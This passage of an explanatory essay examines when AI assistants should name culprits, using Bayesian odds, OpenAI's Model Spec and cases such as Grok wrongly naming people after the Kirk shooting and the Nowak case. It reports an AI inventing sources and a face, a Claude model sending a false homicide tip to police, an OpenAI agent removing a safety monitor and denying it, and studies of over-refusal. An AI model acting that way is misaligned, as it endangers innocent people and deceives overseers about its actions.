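A deeper problem is that the same facts affect both measures. Better sources can raise an analyst's confidence and also push the probability towards 0% or 100%. The study illustrates this with a judgement about two imaginary countries. It treats "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" as sensible when held with moderate confidence, but calls "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical, because an analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain.

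An assistant can make a similar mistake at 72%. It might reach that figure by treating the loader as ten times more probable under group A, then add "low confidence" because it doubts the factor of ten. If it thinks a lower factor is more realistic, it should lower the probability. "Low confidence" is appropriate when 72% is its best estimate after allowing for those doubts, and further evidence could easily move it either way. The two are easy to confuse because people often use "confident" to mean "likely" in everyday speech, as Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* points out.

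The study is good evidence that the official guidance was inconsistent, since it draws on that guidance and on analysts' discussions. It is weaker evidence about how often individual reports went wrong, because it doesn't count errors or test whether readers made worse decisions, and it says only that "moderate" appears to be the default. Although the study dates from 2019, neither of the later amendments to the directive defines the three levels, so the cause it identified is still there. Its proposals ranged from clearer guidance to abandoning the levels altogether, and it asked readers which they preferred.

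Britain has kept confidence levels but tightened how they are assigned. Its analysts use a shared tool to rate the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then state what remains uncertain, what effect that has and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence. In the hospital case, the thin information would keep the rating down even if the analyst had reasoned perfectly.

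An assistant's explanation of its confidence level is more useful than the rating itself. A user may not know whether "low" refers to the sources or the assumptions, and may have seen a different scale elsewhere. A reason such as "This depends mainly on one program that other attackers could have bought" can be understood without knowing the scale. If there is room for only one, the assistant should give the reason.

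## The case for declining to name anyone

When an assistant attaches a probability to a name, users can decide whether to act on it, but the suspect has no say. If the administrator at the second hospital spends an evening looking for group A's tools and finds nothing, she has wasted that time by her own choice. Suppose the assistant had instead suggested a technician whom the first hospital had recently dismissed. A wrong guess would harm the technician, though he never agreed to take the risk. Even a perfectly calibrated "20% chance that it was the technician" could keep him from getting his next job.

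An assistant can also repeat its mistake to many people. Human experts who look at the same weak evidence will often suspect different culprits, so their errors partly cancel out, but a single model tends to give everyone the same answer. If a thousand people ask about the hospital and the assistant always names group A, its answers will be either all right or all wrong.

An assistant that names people on inconclusive evidence will also seldom find out which of its answers were wrong. Someone wrongly named in a newspaper can complain, and the paper can publish a correction, but someone wrongly named in a private conversation has no published record to find, and the assistant may give the same answer the next day. Publishing the truth doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, and got misinformation both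 before and after it had published articles about that content and those claims.

### Wrong names after violent events

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. By late afternoon the next day, the authorities had neither caught him nor released a suspect's name, as Abels, Briceño and Tuquero (2025) reported. Meanwhile, people on X were spreading a rumour that the gunman was a man called Michael Mallinson. The New York Times traced the rumour to an account posing as a Fox television station in Reno, according to Futurism.

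Users asked Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies publicly to posts on X, whether the rumour was true. Grok called Mallinson the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", and described him as a registered Democrat from Utah. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) found that none of those outlets had reported this. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, lived in Toronto and was there during the shooting. NDTV reported that thousands of posts called him the culprit and that he said they had "shocked" him.

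Grok attributed the accusation to sources that had accused nobody. This made its answer look like a properly relayed attribution, which only made the rumour more believable. Grok could have truthfully answered that day that the authorities hadn't named anyone.

CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before officials released the real suspect's name. Grok eventually admitted the error, but by then the wrong person's name and face were circulating on X. Google's AI Overview, a summary that sometimes appears above search results, also wrongly identified Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the person of interest the FBI was looking for. The claim appeared in searches for Kozak's name on Thursday evening and was gone by Friday morning. Google told CBS News that its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context.

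Chatbots misidentify bystanders too. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, Grok labeled a photograph of the man who had disarmed one of the attackers as showing an Israeli hostage. It again cited CNN among its sources, according to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025).

In January 2026 a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users asked Grok to "unmask" him, and Grok generated a picture of a man's bare face. No program can recover a face that the camera didn't record, and the digital-image specialist Hany Farid told NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that these tools tend to invent facial details. The picture spread with the name Steve Grove, though it was unclear where the name came from. Angry strangers attacked the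 Facebook page of Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Missouri, and also turned on Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. PolitiFact reported that the shop owner resembled the generated face but had never been to Minnesota. Grok may not have supplied the name, but the face it invented gave people something to match a name to.

In June 2026, Hampshire police released footage of officers handcuffing Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, as he lay dying of stab wounds. His killer had claimed to be the victim of a racist attack. Posts on X claimed to identify the officers, and when people asked Grok to check, it wrongly confirmed two names. One was Christi Hill, who had left the force twenty months before the stabbing, and the other was a serving officer who was abroad at the time (Devlin, Nguyen and Rhoden-Paul, *Woman falsely identified as officer in Nowak case 'scared for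 safety'*).

Grok posted the names on a Tuesday and withdrew them that Thursday, citing a "mistake in visual identification". In between, strangers wrote that Hill didn't deserve to live and called on others to find her family. Police moved her to a safe house, and the serving officer also went into hiding. Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’* quotes Hill as saying that a few derogatory comments became an "onslaught of thousands of people" within four or five hours. A correction that takes two days is far too slow to prevent abuse that spreads this quickly.

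Assistants that act on their own can send false information directly to the authorities. In October 2026, Viviani reported in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that a Claude model had posed as someone who knew about an unsolved killing and submitted a false tip. Anthropic and the police both confirmed it. A rule about what an assistant may write to its user would not cover such a case.

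Nobody can work out from these cases how often chatbots accuse the wrong person, because most involve Grok, whose public replies journalists can read, and no one has counted how often it answered correctly or declined. The rumours about Mallinson and Hill began with people, but Grok appeared to confirm them independently. That matters because people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online, as the Penn State professor S. Shyam Sundar told CBS News.

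### How sure is sure enough

The earlier comparison of benefit and harm becomes a scoring rule if a correct name is worth 1 point, a wrong name costs c points (the harm divided by the benefit) and declining scores 0. If the name has a probability p of being right, the average score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

The table applies this threshold to the hospital, where group A's probability is 72%.

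| Cost of a wrong name (c) | Name only above | Average score for naming group A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.44 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.40 |
| 19 | 95% | −4.60 |

Naming group A passes only the first test.

The right value of c depends heavily on who the suspect is. A state agency such as the FSB has spokesmen, lawyers and a long record of similar accusations, so another mistaken one from a chatbot will barely affect it. A label such as "group A" refers to unidentified people, so an error mostly harms whoever searches for the wrong traces. A private person can lose a job, friends or a home, and has no press office. Hill had to issue her own statement, and complained that the police hadn't publicly cleared her. A student whose teacher wrongly accuses them of using AI is in a similar position. Some people have sued chatbot companies, but a court can act only after the harm has happened.

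Because c is a ratio of harm to benefit, it also depends on how useful a right name would be. The administrator at the second hospital can act on "group A" at once. Someone who asks on the evening of a shooting which private citizen did it usually can't do anything useful with the answer, since the police are already looking. When the benefit is small and the harm is large, c can easily exceed 19.

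For states, the ratio can go the other way when the asker is powerful. A minister who wrongly believes that a foreign government attacked a hospital could impose sanctions or order retaliation, and c would then be enormous. But ministers have intelligence services to advise them, and few people who ask an assistant about a cyber attack have that kind of power.

The rule also requires well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose c is 19 and a model assigns a 96% probability to a suspect, but such attributions are right only 75% of the time. The model will name the suspect and score −4 on average. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage where the threshold is highest, because the model gives names that the rule was meant to prevent.

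### Ways of declining

An assistant can decline to name anyone and still tell the user a good deal. A complete refusal, such as "I can't speculate about who did this", leaves the user with nothing. It suits a request that has no safe partial answer, such as the request to unmask the agent in Minneapolis, although even there the assistant could have explained why a generated face would be useless.

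An assistant can also give a less specific answer. Suppose that groups A and B are both criminal gangs and that criminals also account for half of the 20% assigned to "someone else". The probability of "a criminal group" is then 90%, which is above the 80% threshold, while the probability of "group A" is below it. For the attack on Poland's energy sector, the assistant could say "a group linked to Russia" and avoid the dispute over which one. The user loses some detail, however, and the administrator at the second hospital would no longer know which traces to look for first. A vague description can also identify an individual, as former colleagues would recognize "a technician who was dismissed last month" without a name.

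Security firms can also label attackers without saying who they are. Mandiant labels activity it can't yet classify with the letters "UNC", for "uncategorised", followed by a number. It used UNC2452 for the intruders who got into US government networks in 2020 through SolarWinds software. Defenders could immediately share the intruders' traces under that label. In April 2022 Mandiant judged the evidence good enough to merge UNC2452 into APT29, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft uses "Storm" numbers for the same purpose. An assistant can't easily invent labels like these, because it usually has no record of what it called the same attackers in someone else's conversation, but it can use one that a firm has already published.

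The most helpful way of declining is to explain what would settle the question. For the hospital, that means the network logs and a check on whether the loader is for sale. On the afternoon of 11 September 2025, an assistant could have answered a question about Kirk's killer like this:

> The authorities have not named a suspect. Posts on X accuse a particular man, but I can't find a news report that supports them, so I won't repeat his name. The first reliable identification will probably come from the FBI or Utah officials.

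The user learns where the investigation stands, that the rumour has no support, and where to look next, and nobody in Toronto is threatened because of the answer.

### Why models guess instead

Chatbots decline less often than they should, and Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to two stages of a model's development. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen such a fact only once has little to learn it from. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong when it answers. Who carried out a particular crime is often also a fact that follows no pattern.

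The second stage could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns as much as a false accusation. In the scoring rule, c and the threshold are both 0. To get the highest score, a model should name somebody every time, even if the name has only a 2% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

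OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher. With c, the penalty for a wrong answer, set at 1, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, although SimpleQA is deliberately hard.

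Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in every test question. For example, a question might include the instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% sure, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. For a threshold t, the penalty is t / (1 − t), which is the naming rule solved for c.

Their argument explains why a model might guess rather than decline, but it doesn't prove that test scores caused any particular false accusation. Grok's answer about Mallinson also depended on a fake news account. There is some evidence, though, that chatbots became more willing to answer questions about the news and that the extra answers were poor. In a separate regular audit, NewsGuard questions ten chatbots about false claims in circulation. In August 2024 they gave no answer 31% of the time, debunked the claim 51% of the time and repeated it 18% of the time. A year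 later they always answered, debunking the claim 65% of the time and repeating it 35% of the time. Roughly, 14 right answers and 17 wrong ones had replaced every 31 refusals. Only 45% of the extra answers were therefore right, which is below the 50% needed to justify answering even if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good. The comparison is rough because both the models and the claims changed over the year.

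### Setting a limit on false attributions

The scoring rule depends on the model's own probabilities, which may be badly calibrated. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, avoids relying on them directly by using conformal risk control, which sets the threshold from past cases with known answers. Li applied this method to alerts from programs that watch a network for suspicious traffic. The system labels the technique behind each alert, not the culprit. Its four labels, which follow a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, are flooding a service with traffic, guessing passwords, exploiting a software flaw and scanning for ways in.

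Suppose a security team will accept false labels on at most 5% of alerts. The method then works like this:

1. A language model gives each of the four techniques a share of the probability.
2. Li runs the model on alerts with known answers and finds a cut-off that the correct technique passes at least 95% of the time.
3. For each new alert, the system lists every technique that passes the cut-off.
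4. If the list contains exactly one technique, the system reports it. If it contains several or none, the system hands the alert to a human analyst.

For example, with a cut-off of 40%, the system would give an answer if the shares were 72%, 20%, 5% and 3%, but not if they were 50%, 45%, 3% and 2%, because then two techniques pass. It can report a wrong technique only if the right one has failed the cut-off, and step 2 limits how often that happens.

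Li tested six language models on three sets of network data with four error limits. The rate of false labels stayed within the limit in 90.3% of these configurations. On average, the system labelled 83.4% of alerts correctly without human help.

The limit has a weakness because it is a share of all alerts, including those the system declines to label. At 5%, it allows 50 false labels in 1,000 alerts. A system can stay within it by labeling every alert and getting 50 wrong, by labeling only 50 and getting them all wrong, or by never labeling anything. Li saw a conventional classifier label nothing in one run, though this did not recur when Li retrained it. Similarly, an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect result if its developer measured only false accusations.

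Li's remedy is to also require a minimum number of answers. If the system must label at least half the alerts and may mislabel at most 5% of all alerts, no more than a tenth of its labels can be wrong, and it must label at least 45% of alerts correctly. Li also proves that giving coarser labels lowers the measured error without making the model better at distinguishing the techniques. An assistant that moves from "group A" to "a criminal group" will be right more often for the same reason. That is fine as long as nobody concludes that it has become better at identifying groups.

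The guarantee would be much harder to obtain for culprits. It assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, but attackers change their methods or plant false clues. Li had large collections of labelled network traffic, while confirmed culprits are scarce. A list of suspects may also omit the real culprit, whereas Li's list of four techniques was complete for the data.

### What refusal withholds

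People who favour naming reasonably reply that refusal can hide facts that are already public. In the Minneapolis case, the Department of Homeland Security would not name the agent. But details that the US vice-president had given matched a federal court filing that named him, and NPR and the *Star Tribune* published his name. An assistant that still declined to give it would have kept nothing secret, and would have left the two Groves worse off, since the real name was the best evidence that neither of them was involved.

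The scoring rule can allow for this. It gives declining a score of 0, as if silence did no harm. If silence costs d points, the threshold falls to

(c − d) / (1 + c)

With c at 4 and d at 0.5, the threshold drops from 80% to 70%, so group A's 72% is enough. When a court or several independent newsrooms have established a fact, p is close to 1, and the assistant should relay the fact under almost any values of c and d.

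A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) tested many models on a large set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, along with some that were dangerous. Models that refused more of the dangerous prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. An assistant trained never to accuse anybody could well refuse to answer "Who attacked Sony Pictures?", or even a question about a convicted murderer.

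But other measurements suggest that models decline too rarely. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, left out necessary details or rested on false premises. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which improves results in mathematics, made models on average 24% worse at recognising when to decline. In OpenAI's comparison, the newer model declined 51 more questions in every hundred than the older one and gave only 2 fewer correct answers, which suggests that models can decline more often without losing many correct answers. All these results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests was about culprits, so they show that models can decline too often or too rarely, but not which is more common in attribution.

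The rule should be narrow because over-refusal also does harm. The case for declining is strongest when the assistant would have to infer that a private person was responsible, c is high, and nobody else has made a supported accusation. It is much weaker when the assistant would only be relaying a court's finding, and it gives no reason to withhold facts that clear someone. When X users asked Grok about Christi Hill, an assistant that refused to discuss any individual would have avoided accusing her, but a better one would also have said that she left the police in 2024, if it could find that out.

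## What AI developers tell their models to do

How readily an assistant names a suspect depends heavily on its developer, which trains it and writes the rules it is meant to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules for the GPT models behind ChatGPT in the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a rulebook in September.

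The Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what OpenAI means by them. Honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. To minimise harm, a model must respect firm safety limits and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected. None of these values is specifically about attribution, so applying them to a hospital breach or a leaked memo takes some inference.

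OpenAI also ranks instructions. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). Root rules come from OpenAI's Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. In this ranking, a developer is a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that yield even to implicit signs of what someone wants (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The same question can therefore get different answers in different products. A security firm could tell the model to give a probability for every suspect, while a hospital could tell its patient help desk never to discuss suspects.

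### Who breached the hospital?

For the hospital breach, the five values mostly support an answer that gives a probability and a level of confidence. Telling the administrator at the second hospital about group A supports her agency, and telling her how weak the evidence is keeps the answer honest. A mistake would do little harm to a group known only by a label. The values don't settle whether the probability should be a number or a word.

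Earlier versions of the Spec gave similar advice. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions as ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. A revision in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In the hospital case, following that section would presumably mean telling the user that the assistant hasn't seen the network logs and, if it can't search the web, when its information ends.

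OpenAI has also tried to make its models less evasive. In September 2025 it changed the Spec's refusal style to "safe completion", in which a model answers as fully as it safely can. In March 2026 it updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to cut both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Both faults matter in attribution, and fixing one could make the other worse, since a model that learns to drop caveats may also drop the "probably" from "probably group A".

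Two of the values conflict if the administrator writes, "Just give me a name, no hedging." Her instruction favours answering "group A", while honesty favours keeping the doubt. The Spec tells the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and the administrator may not have thought about what happens if the name is wrong. "Probably group A" gives her the name and keeps the doubt, adding only one word.

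The conflict is harder to resolve if the evidence points to the first hospital's dismissed technician. The administrator would benefit from knowing that a former employee may be responsible, but the suspicion could ruin an innocent man. The assistant could suggest checking whether anyone who has left either hospital still has a working login. That would give her most of the benefit of knowing about the suspicion without accusing the technician.

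### Which employee leaked this memo?

Suppose a newspaper publishes a company's internal memo about planned redundancies. The personnel manager asks the company's AI assistant, which can search company files and access logs, "Which employee leaked this memo?" Twelve people received the memo. The logs show that one of them, Maria, opened it four times the night before publication.

Without the log, each of the twelve recipients is equally likely to be the source, so the odds that Maria leaked the memo are 1 to 11. Suppose the log is five times as probable if Maria leaked it as if any one of the others did. Her odds become 5 to 11, a probability of 31%. If there is also a 20% chance, given all the evidence, that the source was not one of the twelve, her probability falls to 25% and each of the others is at 5%, so Maria is probably innocent even though she is the most likely source among the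 recipients.

The manager's question assumes that an employee was responsible, but a contractor may have found a printout, or an intruder may have read someone's mail. OpenAI says the August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Here, an assistant could sensibly tell the manager that nothing yet shows an employee was responsible.

In October OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on how models should use context, such as earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes its rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh how useful the information is against the risk that it is out of date, open to misreading or unsuitable for the audience. It should also keep what a user has said separate from what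 it has inferred. In one of the Spec's examples, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, a suspicion about Maria that might belong in a private answer to the manager should not appear in a report to the whole department.

Under these rules, the assistant should not say that Maria leaked the memo, because the log shows only that she opened it. It is less clear whether the assistant should search the logs at all, or mention her. Searching would be faithful to the manager, since the records belong to the company and investigating a leak is an ordinary part of his job. But the assistant should also care about the people affected, and Maria could lose her job, which is a reason for caution.

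The root rules don't resolve this conflict. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis at the root level on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". No employer can override such a rule, but it isn't obvious that a work log counts as private information when the manager is allowed to read it. The part about laws could matter more, because if the memo revealed wrongdoing, the law might protect whoever leaked it, and an assistant that helped identify the source could be helping the company break that law.

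A first answer that respects both sides might be:

> The logs don't show who leaked the memo. Some recipients opened it shortly before publication, but that is weak evidence, because people often reread a memo about redundancies. Someone could also have photographed a screen or found a printout. Before you question anyone, I'd preserve the logs and ask your lawyers whether the source has legal protection.

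The manager will probably ask which recipients those were. He can open the log himself, so refusing would not hide Maria's name, and it would leave him without the reasons for doubting her guilt. Describing her log entries and adding that she is probably innocent may therefore protect her better than refusing. The Spec's values allow this answer but don't clearly require it.

He could also ask for a document arguing that Maria did it. The Spec says GPT should be objective by default and should not take a side just because it thinks the user would like that, but users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective. A one-sided argument is harmless in a school debate but could get Maria fired in a disciplinary hearing, so allowing GPT to argue a side conflicts with care for the people affected.

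The same question is easy to answer when a newspaper reader pastes the memo into ChatGPT. The reader has no decision to make and ChatGPT has no logs, so it should say that it can't tell.

### When the assistant can act

An assistant with access to the company's systems could email the head of security or lock Maria's account. One of OpenAI's root-level rules requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. The rule is relevant to failures like the false homicide tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police, although it doesn't apply to Claude. A new note also bars GPT from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task.

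KIberblick describes an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when a supplier's bank details have changed. Locking someone's account on a 25% suspicion seems to call for at least as much caution. However, the October revision moved a broader principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the move but reported a view that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do.

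### Claude's constitution

Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. The October revision, if anything, widened the difference. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes Anthropic as saying it trained its Claude 4 models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Those models are no longer Anthropic's newest, but the three adjectives are useful for thinking about the two requests.

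Helpfulness is a reason to give the hospital administrator a name, honesty is a reason to state the doubt, and harmlessness is a reason to decline when the suspect is a private person. For group A, one answer can satisfy all three. For Maria, an assistant of good character would not present a guess as a finding. But a decent person in its place might refuse to search the logs or might search them carefully, and general virtues don't determine which to do. This is an inference from broad descriptions of Claude's training, and a more specific instruction from Anthropic or the company using Claude could change the answer.

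### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule shows what a developer is aiming for, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin points out that the week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Wrongly denying an action differs from wrongly accusing a person, but an assistant that misreports its own actions could also misreport which logs it searched before it named someone.

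*SpecEval* measures adherence by having one model answer prompts and another judge the answers. This makes it practical to test many rules, but the judge can make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. If both treat Maria's late-night reading as strong evidence, the judge will approve a bad accusation.

In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, the newer model declined to answer far more often than the older one. This comparison comes closer to a developer's own test of the rule on uncertainty. But a wrong answer to one of SimpleQA's short factual questions doesn't harm any particular person, so the result doesn't show whether a model becomes more careful when it might accuse someone.

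A developer could test this by keeping the evidence the same and changing the suspect. Suppose the evidence always supports a probability of 72%, and the suspect is a foreign intelligence agency in one prompt, a labelled group in another and a named employee in a third. A model that weighs harm should name the employee least often. It should name each suspect more often as the probability rises. The test should also include a case in which a court has convicted the employee, to catch models that refuse to discuss any private person.

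Users can make a smaller check themselves. The Spec requires the model to give full and accurate answers about how it used context, so KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalised an answer. The personnel manager could ask which files the assistant had relied on. He would still need to compare the reply with the files, because the explanation could be wrong too.

### Principles or fixed rules

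Critics can fairly say that this leaves too much to the model's judgement. Two managers with the same log might get different answers, and Maria couldn't know in advance which one her employer would get. Mowshowitz complains more specifically that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits that complaint, since hardly anyone would want the draft to reveal the news. The memo is harder because the person asking has a legitimate reason to want the information.

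OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that fixed rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, so models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't apply. The Spec adds that a model which follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users did not anticipate. It also warns against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that.

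Two of the earlier cases support this reply. A rule against naming private people would have kept an assistant from clearing Christi Hill. A rule to repeat only what major news organisations report does not help when a model wrongly attributes a report to CNN, as Grok did.

OpenAI also has a reason not to let its models rely entirely on their own judgement. *Our approach to the model spec* argues that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reason for a model to give weight to the personnel manager's request even if it dislikes leak investigations. It doesn't settle how much weight Maria's interests should get, since she isn't in the conversation and can't give the model instructions.

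Developers also have their own interests. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. A company with that goal may prefer its models to say nothing about people who could sue, even when an accurate answer would help the user or clear a suspect.

The developers' reply is a good argument against relying only on fixed rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint about easy examples. OpenAI could keep its general values and add a worked example like the memo, including the odds and the legitimate interests of both the manager and Maria. The model would still have to use judgement in new cases, and people outside the company would have a clearer idea of what OpenAI considers good judgement.

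## How far the evidence in a cyber attack can take anyone

A model's answer about who carried out a cyber attack can be no better than the evidence it has, however carefully it follows its developer's rules. According to Talos, Cisco's security research arm, analysts compare a new attack with older ones by looking at the victims, the infrastructure, the malware, small identifiable traces such as file names, and the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures. Investigators may also consider language and working hours, and governments can add secret intelligence.

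| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | What an assistant usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware code | Two programs have a common source | Attackers copy, buy and leak code, or insert a rival's code on purpose | Published analyses, and the program itself only if a user supplies it |
| Infrastructure | Two attacks used the same servers, addresses or accounts | Attackers rent, share and hijack machines | Published addresses, but not who paid for them |
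| TTPs | Two attackers work in similar ways | Many groups use the same tools, and anyone can imitate a published profile | Published profiles, and details of the new attack only if someone has described it |
| Language and working hours | Where the attackers may live | Attackers can change language settings and work at night | A few published examples |
| Victims | Who had a motive | Several groups may want the same target | News reports and victims' own statements |
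| Secret intelligence | Who did it, and sometimes who ordered it | Informants lie, and agencies misread intercepts | An official accusation, seldom the evidence |

Code, infrastructure and TTPs can link a new attack to an earlier one, but they point to the culprit only if someone attributed the earlier attack correctly. If researchers were wrong about which group used the loader before the hospital breach, the analyst's 72% is wrong too.

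The choice of victim is stronger evidence for some groups than for others. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, used a language model to extract data from 13,308 public reports on cyber threats. They found that 77% of the reported attacks by Sandworm, the group that ESET suspects in the Polish case, hit Ukrainian victims. North Korea's Lazarus Group had victims in 72 countries or regions, so a victim's location is much weaker evidence of whether Lazarus was responsible. Almost a third of attackers had only one known motive, one kind of victim and one target region. But 55% of attackers appeared in a single report, so many of them may look specialised only because nobody has seen their other attacks.

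### Where the hospital's 72% comes from

The analyst starts with base rates. Before considering the loader, she gives group A a 30% chance of being behind an attack like this one, group B 20% and someone else 50%. She then estimates how often each would use this loader. For each suspect, she multiplies the two figures and divides the result by the sum of all three products to get the final probability.

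| Suspect | Before the evidence | Probability of using the loader | Product | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Group B | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Someone else | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20% |

The products add up to 0.25, so group A's share is 0.18 / 0.25, or 72%. This is Bayes' rule for three suspects instead of two. In the earlier discussion of confidence, a base rate of one in five and a clue that multiplied the odds by ten gave almost the same answer.

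The analyst could estimate the 0.6 from the share of group A's known attacks that used the loader. The 0.1 for "someone else" is much harder to support, because it covers attackers whom nobody has studied.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on each. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Change | Group A | Group B | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
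| None | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Group A's base rate is 20%, and someone else's is 60% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| The loader has leaked, so B and others use it with probability 0.3 | 46% | 15% | 38% |
| The analyst leaves out "someone else" | 90% | 10% | – |
| The analyst counts a copied report as independent evidence | 94% | 2% | 4% |

If the analyst leaves out "someone else", she divides all the probability between the two groups she has heard of, and A's 9-to-1 lead over B becomes a 90% probability of guilt without any new evidence against A. This mistake can also hide the effect of a leak. If B uses the leaked loader with probability 0.3 and the analyst ignores everyone else, she gets 75% for group A, which is higher than her original figure even though her evidence is now weaker.

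Counting a copied report as new evidence is the double counting that Rogers objected to in the Sony case. One firm reports that group A uses the loader, a second firm repeats the claim, and the analyst multiplies by the likelihood ratio of 6 twice. Either this mistake or leaving out "someone else" as a possible attacker is enough to push group A past 80%, the threshold for naming a group when a wrong name does four times as much harm as a right one does good.

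The arithmetic also shows roughly how much evidence a serious accusation needs. To get from 30% to 95%, the analyst needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 44. Two independent clues as strong as the loader give only 36, so she would need a third.

### A forged clue at the 2018 Winter Olympics

All of these figures assume that the loader is a genuine trace of whoever used it. During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, attackers disrupted the Games' website and reporters' Wi-Fi, and many people couldn't print their tickets. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, contained clues that pointed to several different culprits.

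Some clues pointed to Lazarus. Talos noticed that the malware erased only the beginning of large files, as a program from a Lazarus offshoot did. Other clues pointed to China. Intezer, another security firm, found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a group called APT3. But APT3's tool derived from Mimikatz, which anyone can download, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds. Intezer also found a function for creating encryption keys that it had seen only in malware from another group, APT10. Finally, the malware spread through networks in much the same way as NotPetya, which had crippled computers in Ukraine the year before.

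The most convincing clue was a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools normally add to a program, listing the tools that built it. The record in the erasing program was identical to one in Lazarus malware. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, said the record matched no other file it knew of, clean or malicious.

Kaspersky's analysts gained access to an affected server at a hotel near the Games and found that the attackers' motives and methods didn't fit Lazarus well. They compared the hidden record with the program that contained it. According to the record, someone had built the program with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the program referred to a component that didn't exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. Kaspersky concluded in its technical report that someone had deliberately copied the record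 from Lazarus malware.

The analysts found another copy of the erasing program with a record that looked genuine. The copy's timestamp suggested that the attackers had built it just after hitting the hotels, and Kaspersky thinks they forgot to add the forged record because they were in a hurry.

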